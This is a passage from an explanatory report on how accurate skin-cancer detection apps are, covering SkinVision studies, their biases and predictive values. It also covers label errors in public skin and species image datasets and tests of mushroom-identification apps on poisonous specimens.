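Freeman and colleagues searched for every test of an automated app published by April 2019 and found nine studies of six named apps. The samples ranged from 15 to 199 lesions. Six studies used tissue examination as the reference standard, though some of them accepted a dermatologist's opinion for part of the lesions. The other three compared the app's ratings with a dermatologist's view of which lesions needed investigating. This comparison measures agreement with the dermatologist and can't reveal a cancer that both missed.

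The Dutch app SkinVision did best, with 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity when only a high-risk rating counts as a flag. Both figures come from a single study of 108 lesions at a Dutch dermatology department. Only 35 of the lesions were cancers or precancers, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 63–92% for sensitivity and 67–87% for specificity. The review also shows that results varied with the version of the app and the lesions tested.

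| Version of SkinVision | Lesions tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 144 pigmented | 73% | 83% |
| Original | 108 pigmented and unpigmented | 26% | 75% |
| Revised | 144 pigmented | 88% | 79% |
| Revised | 108 pigmented and unpigmented | 71% | 56% |
| Revised, with questionnaire | 108 pigmented and unpigmented | 80% | 78% |

The original app could detect only melanoma, so its sensitivity fell sharply when the sample included other cancers, many of which have no dark pigment. In the last row, patients also answered questions about the lesion's texture, size and symptoms. Their answers raised specificity by 22 percentage points, so a good deal of the headline result comes from information that is not in the photograph.

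SkinVision's predecessor, SkinScan, had the worst result. In a study of 15 lesions, it rated none of the five melanomas as high risk. If medium risk also counts as a flag, it caught one of the five and wrongly flagged four of the ten harmless moles. With only five melanomas, the app could have scored zero even if its true sensitivity were about 50%, so the test shows that it was unreliable but can't establish the degree. The review at first attributed this result to skinScan, an unrelated app from the company TeleSkin, and its authors apologised for the mistake.

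### Which way each bias pushes

Selection bias can enter a diagnostic study when someone chooses the patients or which of their lesions to test, and when researchers drop cases from the analysis. Seven of the nine studies recruited only patients who were scheduled to have a lesion removed or whom dermatologists were already assessing. Clinicians chose the lesions in five studies, and patients chose them in two.

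A cancer in such a sample has usually looked suspicious to a doctor already. Cancers that look harmless, which an app most needs to catch, tend to be missing, which raises measured sensitivity. Some researchers also excluded hard cases on purpose. One study left out lesions that were "difficult to diagnose", and most studies accepted only pigmented spots, although 2–8% of melanomas lack pigment. esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* reports that a British team tested a consumer app and a research app on 116 images, including unpigmented melanomas and Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. Both apps failed to recognise the rare cancers.

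Clinic samples may, however, understate how well an app passes harmless lesions at home (its specificity), because a harmless mole that worried a doctor enough for a referral looks more like cancer than most harmless moles do. A study of SkinVision at several Dutch hospitals in 2020 enrolled 372 patients, with a median age of 71, and tested 418 suspicious lesions and 367 benign controls. The app correctly passed 80.1% of the controls but only 45.5% of the suspicious lesions that proved harmless. The overall specificity of 70.4% combines the two groups, so the researchers could have raised it by adding more controls. Freeman and colleagues expect accuracy to be worse among ordinary users. They are very likely right about sensitivity, but for specificity it depends on whether users photograph every mole or only the ones that frighten them.

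The photographs raise both measures. In seven of the nine studies, researchers or clinicians operated the app, and in the other two they gave it good-quality archived images. Those taking photographs typically followed a standard procedure with one phone model, and some tried up to ten times to get an acceptable picture of a lesion, but they still had trouble with large or ulcerated lesions, skin folds and tanned skin. Results can also depend on the phone. In the 2020 hospital study, SkinVision's sensitivity was 91.0% on an iPhone and 83.0% on an Android device. None of these tests covered the further problems people have when photographing a mole on their own shoulder blade.

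Researchers in Graz, Austria, tested an algorithm on 1,428 photographs that people had taken with their own phones, and found a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 80.9%. But their reference standard was the opinion of three dermatologists looking at the same photographs. If a picture was too poor to show a cancer, both the dermatologists and the algorithm could miss it, and the study would not count the error.

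Excluding unreadable images can distort a result more than any other single choice. Six of the nine studies excluded lesions that the app did not rate, and the share excluded reached 45% in a study at a Dutch skin cancer awareness day, the only one to recruit from the general public. Visitors chose up to two lesions each, and clinicians photographed each lesion up to five times. SkinVision could not rate 90 of the 199 lesions. Experts judged nine of the other 109 to be cancerous or precancerous, and the app rated six of those nine as high risk, a sensitivity of 67%. If such lesions were equally common among the 90 it could not rate, there were about seven more that it did not flag, and its sensitivity was about 37% (six of 16).

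Another team photographed each lesion at least three times and excluded lesions whose ratings conflicted too much. This removed 31 of 195 lesions, in addition to 20 unreadable ones. Skin Analytics, which develops a rival system for clinics, objected that conflicting ratings are a fault of the technology and belong in the results. A home user who takes one photograph would see only one of the conflicting ratings and have no reason to doubt it.

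Failures were rarer in ordinary use, at least among people who persisted. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) studied customers of a Dutch health insurer that offered SkinVision free in 2019. The app could not assess 4.8% of 64,128 photographs, but only 20,777 of the 47,879 people who installed it completed a successful assessment. The data don't show how many of the others tried and failed.

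Doctors don't cut out a mole they think is benign just to check an app, so many studies verified suspicious lesions under a microscope and the rest by eye, without following them up to see whether they changed. This is called differential verification. Suppose three of the 73 lesions recorded as benign in the 108-lesion SkinVision study were really cancers. If the app had also passed them, its sensitivity would be 28 of 38 (74%) instead of 28 of 35 (80%). If the app had flagged them, the study would have counted three correct warnings as false alarms and understated the app's accuracy. The first case seems more likely because faint or unusual cancers are hard for both doctors and software to recognize. In five studies, it is also unclear whether the person making the final diagnosis already knew the app's answer, which would make the diagnosis more likely to agree with the app.

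### The study behind the 95% claim

SkinVision advertises a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 78%. *Accuracy of a smartphone application*, the source of these figures, appeared after the review's search had ended and has several of the same biases. Freeman and colleagues found that 195 of its 285 cancers and precancers came from the earlier clinic studies, in which experts took the photographs. The other 90 were melanomas reported by users, who had uploaded their tissue results after the app rated the lesion medium or high risk and a dermatologist rated it high risk. This group therefore could not include melanomas that the app had rated low risk.

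That selection can make a large difference. In the study, the app's sensitivity for melanoma alone was 92.8%, the highest for any phone app in *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, so it missed about ten of 138 melanomas. If it flagged all 90 melanomas that came from its own users, it found only 38 of the other 48, or 79%. That figure would be higher if the app missed any of the 90, which is possible because the researchers may have tested a newer version than the one that first rated them. For the 6,000 benign lesions, the reference standard was one dermatologist's reading of a single uploaded photograph, so some of them may have been melanomas.

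### Tests since the review

In four prospective tests of SkinVision, researchers enrolled patients before the diagnosis was known. Sensitivity ranged from 57% to 87% and specificity from 27% to 83%, according to *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* (2025). The highest sensitivity, 86.9%, came from the 2020 hospital study. *From ABCD to AI* (2026) contends that apps claiming 95% often struggle to reach 80% when lay people use them in real conditions. That may well be true, but staff handled the phone in most of the tests that reported such numbers, so those tests can't show how well the apps work when lay people use them.

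Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, avoided one of the usual selection problems by testing every pigmented lesion at least 3 millimetres across, plus any smaller suspicious ones. They tested 1,204 lesions on 114 patients at high risk of melanoma at a hospital in Basel. SkinVision rated 224 of the lesions as high risk, almost two per patient, while the dermatologists considered nine suspicious.

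The study's often-cited ranges, 41.3–83.3% for sensitivity and 60.0–82.9% for specificity, come from two reference standards that measure different things. Doctors removed and examined 61 lesions, six of which were melanomas. The app had flagged five of the six (83.3%) and correctly left 60.0% of the other lesions unflagged. The dermatologists also caught five but correctly left 92.7% of the others unflagged. Because there were only six melanomas, the app's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

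The 41.3% sensitivity comes from comparing the app with the combined verdict of a dermatologist and two professional skin scanners. Judging from the reported numbers, about 75 lesions counted as suspicious by this standard, and the app flagged 31 of them. Since the dermatologists suspected only nine lesions, most of the 75 must have been flagged by the scanners. The low sensitivity therefore mainly reflects disagreement among three pieces of software and does not show that the app missed 59% of melanomas. The evidence of false alarms is much stronger, because the app flagged 193 lesions that the dermatologist and both scanners considered benign.

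Other apps have had less testing and worse results. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, downloaded every melanoma app they could find and reported in 2022 that the apps averaged 59% accuracy. The ISIC Archive's *Consumer AI apps* contains only 35 of the test images. Veronica Rotemberg, who led the team, had expected the apps to call everything melanoma but found they tended to miss it. In Practical Dermatology's *Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*, she stressed that the sample was small and that many of the apps also had low specificity.

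*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, January 2026) tested three consumer apps and a general chatbot on 102 clinic photographs with tissue-confirmed diagnoses. The photographs were balanced across skin tones, and half showed cancers.

| App | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rash Detector | 33.3% | 82.4% |
| Rash ID | 43.1% | 64.7% |
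| Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne | 51.0% | 60.8% |

For an app that flags lesions at random, sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, however often it flags them. The sums for these three apps are 116%, 108% and 112%, so they did little better than chance. The four products together missed 62.5% of melanomas. Shah and Agarwal dropped a fifth product because it returned errors for most images, which sensibly kept the test manageable but left the worst customer experience out of the results. The test also used compressed photographs from a hospital's archive, and an app designed to work through its own camera screen might handle new photographs better.

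Two apps can also give the same person opposite advice. HCPLive's *Study Compares Artificial Intelligence Smartphone Applications for Skin Cancer* describes an Australian study of 64 lesions in which one of seven apps marked 31 lesions as suspicious and another marked none. All seven agreed on 9.4% of the lesions. The researchers didn't establish the diagnoses, so the study doesn't show which app was right.

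Systems can score higher when they use better equipment and doctors preselect the patients. Dermsquared's *AI-Based Medical Device Has High Accuracy for Skin Cancer* (2026) reports 93.7% sensitivity for melanoma with DERM+, a clinical system that uses a phone with a dermoscopic lens. Doctors had already selected every patient in that study for a biopsy. The result is good evidence about DERM+ in a clinic, but very little evidence about a consumer app that uses a phone camera without that lens.

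### One cancer in a hundred lesions, or one in two

Even accurate figures for sensitivity and specificity don't tell a user how likely a high-risk result is to be cancer, because that also depends on how common cancer is among the lesions checked. If an app with SkinVision's 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity checked 1,000 lesions, ten of them cancers, it would flag eight of the cancers and miss two. It would also flag 22% of the 990 harmless lesions, or about 218. In a study sample of 1,000 lesions where half are cancers, the same app would flag 400 cancers and 110 harmless lesions.

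| | 10 cancers in 1,000 lesions | 500 cancers in 1,000 lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 8 | 400 |
| Cancers missed | 2 | 100 |
| False alarms | 218 | 110 |
| Share of alarms that are cancers | 3.5% | 78% |
| Share of all-clears that are correct | 99.7% | 80% |

The share of alarms that are cancers is the positive predictive value, or PPV. With *p* for prevalence,

PPV = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

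When *p* is small, the second term in the brackets dominates because most lesions are harmless. Raising specificity to 90% would still leave 99 false alarms for every eight cancers detected, a PPV of 7.5%. Smak Gregoor and colleagues make the same point and suggest offering the app to high-risk groups, where prevalence is higher.

The 99.7% in the bottom row is high mostly because cancer is rare. A low-risk result from the app reduces the estimated chance of cancer from 1% to about 0.26%, which is of some use to a person with an ordinary mole. For someone whose mole has changed shape and started to bleed, the chance is much higher both before and after a low-risk result.

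Half the lesions in Shah and Agarwal's sample were cancers, and they report an average PPV of 67% for the four products. Among 1,000 lesions with ten cancers, products with the same average sensitivity (46.6%) and specificity (72.1%) would detect about five cancers and raise about 276 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the lesions they flagged would be cancers.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while prevalence changes, but the hospital study with control lesions showed that specificity also depends on the mix of harmless lesions. Even so, the app in the example would flag about 22.6% of lesions, close to the 23.5% of Dutch insurance customers' photographs that SkinVision's network rated as high risk. Customers didn't always receive the network's rating, because a panel of dermatologists reviewed the images, downgrading a third of the high-risk ratings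 and upgrading 2.8% of the low-risk ones. Tests of the network alone therefore don't measure the performance of the service that customers used.

### Whether an app brings people to a doctor sooner

Developers argue that accuracy is the wrong measure if the app prompts people to seek care they would otherwise have put off. After the 2020 review, SkinVision said it had helped find more than 40,000 skin cancers and that this proved its benefits outweighed its risks, as Porter reports in *Skin cancer detection apps ‘cannot be relied on’ for an accurate diagnosis*. Prompting earlier care matters because melanoma is far easier to cure when doctors find it early. But the 40,000 includes an unknown number of cancers that patients would have shown a doctor anyway, and there is no matching count of cancers that the app wrongly rated low risk.

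Smak Gregoor and colleagues used Dutch insurance records to compare 18,960 people who had used the app with 56,880 matched customers who had not. Over a year, 6.0% of the users had an insurance claim for a skin cancer or precancer, against 4.6% of the others. The gap was much wider for harmless moles and benign growths, for which 5.9% of the users and 1.7% of the others had claims. Each additional cancer or precancer detected cost the health system €2,567, most of it for the care of benign lesions.

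But app users may worry more about their skin than non-users do. Those who received only low-risk ratings still had about twice as many claims for benign lesions as their matched controls, which is hard to attribute to the app's advice. People who were already worried might have found their cancers without an app.

A randomised trial removes that problem by assigning access by lot. Researchers in Rotterdam invited about 226,000 customers of another Dutch insurer, and 19,009 agreed to take part. Three fifths of them got free access to SkinVision, and the rest got their usual care. The trial's report, a preprint, gives these results after a year:

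| | App offered | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claims for benign lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 |

The difference in cancers is not statistically significant, unlike the difference in benign lesions. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports rates for melanoma alone of 0.26% with the app and 0.31% without it. An insurer and SkinVision funded the trial, so hostile sponsors don't explain its disappointing result.

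The trial doesn't rule out that the app finds extra cancers. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a slight decrease to an increase of 0.85 percentage points, which would be more than a third above the rate in usual care. The analysis also counted everyone who was offered the app, whether or not they used it, which dilutes any effect. Marlies Wakkee, who led the research, told a conference in 2026 that the comparison group may have been unusually quick to see a doctor. The researchers had told them to visit their general practitioner about any worrying spot, and participants as a whole were nearly three times as likely to have a cancer or precancer diagnosed as people who ignored the invitation. The trial therefore compared the app with a nearly free reminder to see a doctor.

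Counting diagnoses also can't fully test the claim that the app leads people to the doctor sooner. If it did, their melanomas should be thinner at diagnosis, but neither the insurance study nor the published trial results report thickness.

An app can also keep people away from the doctor. In a pilot study described by MDedge, Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their general practitioner about a lesion whether a low-risk rating would change their minds, and half said they would stay at home. Suppose that 100 users have a cancer and 90 of them already plan to see a doctor. At 80% sensitivity, the app would wrongly reassure 18 of the 90, and if half of those stayed at home, nine diagnoses would be delayed. The app would flag eight of the other ten users, so it could speed up at most eight diagnoses. If only 50 of the 100 had planned a visit, the app would delay five diagnoses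 and could speed up as many as 40. Nobody has yet measured what proportion of app users already plan to see a doctor, and patients may not do what they say they would. Wakkee's team is now studying their actual behaviour.

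## Wrong and uncertain labels in skin and species datasets

In many of the skin-app studies, nobody removed the lesions that looked harmless, so some lesions recorded as benign may have been cancers. The public image sets used to train and compare models have the same weakness. A benchmark score measures how often a model agrees with the labels, which equals its accuracy only if the labels are right. Wrong labels can make the score too low or too high, depending on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the images.

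### Where labels come from

Tissue examination is the usual standard for diagnosing skin cancer, but some lesions remain borderline even under a microscope. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) describes two. A dermatologist and a skin pathologist classified an abnormal growth of pigment cells as malignant because a stain showed that it had lost a particular protein. They classified a cluster of abnormal white blood cells as benign after a further test. Other specialists might have classified these lesions differently.

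Expert panels often label skin images from the photograph alone, without examining the lesion by touch or knowing its history. A majority vote can correct one expert's mistake, a check that single-expert labels lack, but it can't supply information missing from the photograph. Some datasets combine labeling methods. In HAM10000, a widely used set of 10,015 dermoscopic images, every cancer label was confirmed by tissue examination, but many benign labels rest on follow-up visits or expert agreement. Its label errors are therefore more likely to be cancers recorded as benign than the reverse. The review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* lists incomplete biopsy confirmation among the structural limits of public skin datasets.

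Most species labels come from community votes. These work well when several people know the organism, but voters can copy one another or share a misconception. DNA sequencing avoids the vote by comparing part of a specimen's DNA with named sequences in a reference library. It can still go wrong if the library entry is mislabeled, the sample is contaminated, or two related species have nearly identical sequences in the part compared.

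### What label errors do to a score

Suppose a test has two classes, harmful and harmless. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels, and suppose the model's errors are independent of the labellers' errors. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. So

observed score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

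For a model that is 95% accurate and a test with 5% wrong labels, this gives 90.25% + 0.25% = 90.5%. Even a perfect model would score only 95%. With hundreds of species the second term almost vanishes, since the model and the label would have to hit on the same wrong name. If somebody has measured *e*, one can also work backwards in the two-class case:

*a* = (observed score − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

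However, independence is a doubtful assumption, because a model usually trains on labels from the same people who labelled the test. If volunteers regularly record one mushroom under the name of its lookalike, the model learns to do the same, and its wrong answer counts as correct. In the extreme case, if 5% of the test labels are wrong, a model that has learned all the labellers' mistakes scores 100% while being right 95% of the time. Unless the overlap between the model's errors and the labellers' errors is known, the true accuracy can only be placed within *e* of the score. At the same 5% error rate, a score of 95% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 100%.

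The effect on sensitivity can be much larger when harmful cases are rare. In a test set of 1,000 lesions, ten of them cancers, randomly mislabeling 1% would give about ten of the 990 harmless lesions a cancer label and leave nearly all the real cancers correctly labeled. About half of the lesions labeled as cancer would then be harmless, so a perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of about 50%, though its measured accuracy would still be 99%.

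*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) cites an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Noisy labels also harm training. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an experiment in which a melanoma classifier trained on dermatologists' visual labels did significantly worse than one trained on tissue diagnoses.

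### Duplicates and wrong diagnoses in public skin sets

DermaMNIST consists of the HAM10000 images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. HAM10000 often has several images of one lesion, so its 10,015 images show only 7,470 lesions. DermaMNIST's images were split at random, without keeping those of the same lesion together, and Abhishek and colleagues found 641 lesions with images in both the training and test sets. When they moved the affected images into the training set, the test set shrank from 2,005 images to 1,227. They also found 18 pairs of images that HAM10000 lists as different lesions but that show the same one.

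The accuracy of a small standard network rose from 73.5% to 82.5% after the repair, although one would expect the repair to lower the scores. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers, because the repair also enlarged the training set and changed which lesions were in the test set. The same network got 67.6% on 1,511 images from a separate competition test set, which had no overlap with the training images but included kinds of pictures that the training set lacked. The audit shows that the original benchmark was unsound, but it doesn't measure how much the shared lesions had inflated the scores.

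Fitzpatrick17k has a more serious problem, because its diagnoses are not known to be biopsy-confirmed, as Groh (2021) acknowledges in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. The dataset contains 16,577 ordinary photographs of 114 skin conditions, taken from two online atlases. Dermatologists who checked 504 of the images judged 3.4% to be mislabelled and only 69.0% to be clearly diagnostic of the named condition, but they could find only errors visible in the photographs.

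Abhishek and colleagues tested the labels another way, by looking for copies of the same photograph. Their software found 1,425 very similar pairs, and a reviewer confirmed that 1,402 were duplicates. The two pictures had different diagnoses in 93 of the 1,425 pairs. If each conflict means at least one wrong label, at least 3.3% of the labels in these pairs are wrong, which is close to the dermatologists' figure. The agreement is only rough because some pictures belong to several pairs and some diagnoses overlap. For example, Fitzpatrick17k lists basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, separately from two of its subtypes, so two different labels can both be correct.

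The set also includes pictures of plants, animals and X-rays. After removing these, the duplicates, and every group of copies with conflicting labels, Abhishek and colleagues had 11,394 images left, about 31% fewer. Accuracy on a random split was 20.2% in the original benchmark and 24.1% with the cleaned set, but on images verified by a dermatologist it was 26.7% in the original and 4.7% with the cleaned set. The original and cleaned results aren't directly comparable, and the original benchmark was also flawed because its developers chose the best version of the model using the same images they used to report its accuracy.

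Images scraped from the web can be even worse. Abhishek and colleagues describe an audit of a popular monkeypox image set. Researchers covered the diseased skin with black rectangles and trained a model on what was left. The model still classified the images accurately, as Noyan's classifier had done with eight background pixels from each leaf photo.

### What the Diverse Dermatology Images study found

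The Diverse Dermatology Images set avoids much of this noise because every lesion in it had a biopsy. Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, most of them taken with a phone from about 15 centimetres away. They grouped patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale, and matched those with dark skin (types V and VI) to those with light skin (types I and II) by age, sex, date and whether the lesion was malignant. The study is best known for showing that skin-cancer models do worse on dark skin, but it also measured how reliable dermatologists' labels are, and the two results have different causes.

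To measure label noise, the researchers asked three dermatologists to judge each photograph as benign or malignant and took the majority vote. Checked against biopsies, the vote was right for 71% of the cancers and 67% of the benign lesions. Using these votes as labels would therefore have mislabelled about 210 of the 656 images, or 32%. Doctors seldom biopsy obviously harmless spots, so this set contains many ambiguous ones, and most datasets should have a lower error rate. With rare diseases excluded, the panel correctly identified 88% of cancers.

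The panel also did worse on dark skin, where it caught ten of 16 common cancers, compared with about 39 of 42 on light skin. (The paper's text and table give different gaps for all cancers, but the same proportions for the common ones.) The dark-skin sample is small, though the difference is statistically significant. If the panel had supplied the labels for a benchmark, the six cancers it missed on dark skin would have been labeled benign, and a model that missed the same six would have been scored as correct on them. Visual labels can therefore hide the failure that a test across skin tones is meant to detect.

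The other finding concerns selection bias, in this case patients missing from the training data. Daneshjou and colleagues tested three models using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lesion (0.50 for guessing).

| Model | AUC on its original test data | AUC on the new set | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
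| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Model trained on HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Two of the models were trained mostly on images of white patients, and ModelDerm on images of white and Asian patients. Correcting wrong labels in those datasets would not have added the missing patients. When the researchers further trained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model on part of the new set, the gap between light and dark skin closed, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.74 on light skin and 0.74 to 0.77 on dark skin. This is good evidence that the missing images mattered, although the photographs for the extra training and the final test came from the same clinics, which probably helped.

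Rare diseases account for some of the original gap. The researchers classed 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. When the test included only common diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same on both (0.68 and 0.70), while the other two models still did worse on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a later meta-analysis, reports an average gap of 0.07.

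The skin-type labels can be noisy. Of the 1,425 near-identical pairs in Fitzpatrick17k, 803 were given different skin-type labels, and 199 of those differed by more than one step. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the Fitzpatrick scale was never designed as a general measure of skin tone. Daneshjou and colleagues had better information because they could use notes from in-person visits, and their labels differed from those notes in less than 1% of cases.

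### How iNaturalist checks its names

On iNaturalist, a record becomes "Research Grade" when it includes details such as date and place, at least two people have named the organism, and more than two thirds of them agree. The platform tests its vision model against these names.

In iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017), experts named 1,156 organisms, and their answer matched or refined the existing name in 88% of cases and contradicted it in 8%. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* describes a January 2024 test in which staff drew 1,000 records at random and asked people with a history of identifying each organism to name it again. The test involved 887 people, and each record had four validators on average. Of the 534 Research Grade records, 95% were correct, 2% incorrect and 3% uncertain. In the whole sample,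 including records without a confirmed name, 87% were correct.

Repeats gave similar results. In the second round, iNaturalist (2024) found that 97% of Research Grade records were correct, but only 79% of those still awaiting confirmation. The third round, which used a larger sample of 10,000 records, gave 95%, as did the fourth, according to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024). Separately, 50 experts reviewed plant records from three national parks in Western Australia and found Research Grade names to be 97% accurate, according to Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia*.

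These figures depend on the validators, whose answers iNaturalist assumed to be right. The validators could see the names already on each record, and several users objected that this encourages agreement. One user replied that specialists who review museum specimens also see the earlier labels, so museum reviews may have the same bias. However, counting every uncertain record as wrong lowers the 95% figure, since some of those names must be right.

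The averages mostly describe common and often unmistakable species, which is a bigger limitation for assessing poisoning risk. The first sample contained just six Research Grade fungi, one of them misidentified, so the error rate for fungi could be anywhere from under 1% to over 60%.

### Danish mushroom names and the software that suggests them

The Danish records provide better evidence on fungi. In *Automatic Fungi Recognition*, Picek and colleagues report that volunteers named 95.3% of their 2021 finds correctly and experts 97.6%. When every species counts equally, the volunteers' figure falls to 88.5% and the experts' falls only to 97.0%, so volunteers are wrong more often about rarely recorded species. The project judged these names against the ones it finally approved, so an error shared by the finder and the reviewers would not be counted.

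Software may add to such shared errors. All the photographs in the 2021 test came from users who had consulted the Danish app's suggestions. The approved name was the app's first suggestion in 69.3% of cases. If a volunteer accepts a wrong suggestion and no reviewer objects, the software's mistake becomes the label. The training set for the next network included more than 15 months of records made with the app's help, so that network could learn the mistake and be marked correct for repeating it. Reviewers rejected 7.2% of the names that users had chosen with the app, so they did not accept the suggestions automatically. The effect is therefore probably small, but it raises the score.

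FungiTastic, which draws on the same Danish records, includes a separate test set of 2,041 finds, from 725 species, that were identified using DNA. These labels don't depend on votes or on the app, which makes them the best available check on the other labels. But mycologists probably sequence puzzling finds more often than ordinary ones, so the set is unlikely to represent what users photograph.

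FungiTastic also labels each species as poisonous or not, and Picek and colleagues count all inedible species as poisonous because some can cause serious illness. This is a sensible precaution for an app, but in a test it gives a tough, harmless bracket fungus the same label as a death cap. Confusing the two therefore doesn't count as a dangerous error, but mistaking the bracket fungus for an edible species does.

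### When the photograph can't settle the name

A label can be correct and still be more precise than the photograph allows. In iNaturalist's first experiment, 27 Research Grade records were wrong or uncertain, and in at least ten of them the validators questioned the label's precision because they could not exclude a similar species. iNaturalist's rule of thumb is to name a species only if the chance of an alternative is below about 1%. That chance depends partly on location. A staff member explained that he can confidently identify the smooth-handed ghost crab in eastern Australia, where it has two lookalikes, but not in Southeast Asia, where it has about six. Other context can also help. Giving the Danish network the habitat, the month and what the mushroom was growing on raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 83.4%.

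In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on ISIC 2019, a large collection of dermoscopic skin images that includes HAM10000. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared at most about three. The team then showed 190 of these images, mixed with 80 that every network had got right, to six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience each.

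| | Images all networks got right | Images all networks got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' accuracy | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Melanomas recognised by majority vote | 90% | 53% |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern. Good networks and good doctors would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled image, so selecting the images that every network "misses" would also select the mislabelled ones. Two findings count against this as the main explanation. Of the 254 difficult images whose label source Cino and colleagues could trace, 245 had tissue confirmation. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images. If the pictures had been clear and the labels wrong, they should have agreed on a different answer. The comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because the other 80 images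 were unusually easy.

Poor pictures explain part of the difficulty. The dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise inadequate, and a search of the wider collection found 18 more, as well as some duplicates. The rest of the difficulty arose because examining the tissue revealed diagnoses that were not visible on the surface of the skin.

A benchmark that requires one name per image rewards guessing when a photograph fits more than one species. For example, 100 photographs of mushroom caps taken from above might fit an edible species and a poisonous one equally well, while DNA shows that 90 are the edible species and ten the poisonous one. A model would get the best expected score by always naming the edible species. It would score 90% on this test, which has no wrong labels, and misidentify all ten poisonous mushrooms as edible.

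## Mushroom and plant apps tested on poisonous species

A model that always names the edible lookalike when shown a poisonous species can still score 90% on a benchmark, so only tests on poisonous specimens show how often real apps make that mistake. Toxicologists and botanists have run several such tests, most of them small. The apps usually did much worse than classifiers do on curated images, but part of the gap depends on who chose the specimens and who took the pictures.

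### Curated scores and store claims

Researchers still report high scores for mushroom classifiers. In *Combination Ensemble and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for High-Accuracy Classification* (2025), the best of six networks reached 95.55% accuracy on a curated dataset of 24 wild edible species. MobileNetV3-L, from a family of small networks designed for phones, reached 90.55%. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Edible Mushroom Cultivation, Breeding, and Classification*, describes another network that was more than 92% accurate after training on only 2,500 images of wild mushrooms.

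Some app makers advertise similar numbers. On the App Store page for *Mushroom Identifier*, the developer claims 95.07% accuracy and more than 5,000 mushroom species. In the same text, the developer tells users to photograph an insect and credits the results to a large database of insect images, so the accuracy figure may have been copied from a different app.

User ratings are no better as a guide to accuracy. In October 2021, Picek and colleagues looked up several mushroom apps, including Mushroom Identificator, rated 4.3 out of five, and Picture Mushroom, rated 4.2. Each had more than a million downloads. But people who don't know a mushroom can't tell that an app has misidentified it unless they eat it and fall ill.

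### Specimens from a poisons centre

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson et al., 2023) tested both of those apps and iNaturalist on photographs of 78 specimens sent to the poisons information centre and the botanic gardens in Victoria, Australia, during 2020 and 2021. An expert mycologist confirmed each specimen's identity, and three researchers independently ran the photographs through each app. The table gives the share that each app identified correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

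| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% (0–100) | 44% (0–95) | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% (15–56) | 30% (1–58) | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% (0–76) | 40% (0–84) | 27% |

These intervals are much wider than a sample of 78 specimens would produce, since a result of 49% would normally have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. An interval from 0 to 100% makes sense if the researchers treated the three testers as the sample and the testers got very different results. In that case, their scores with Picture Mushroom had a standard deviation of at least 20 points, even though they all used the same photographs. Perhaps they cropped the pictures differently or disagreed about which suggestion to accept. Either way, Picture Mushroom's lead over the other two apps is uncertain, and how someone uses an app may matter as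 much as which app they choose.

Mushroom Identificator had the lowest score on poisonous species but recognised the most death caps. This probably means little, because the three death-cap percentages match nine, ten and four successes in 15 attempts, the number three testers would make if each tried the same five specimens.

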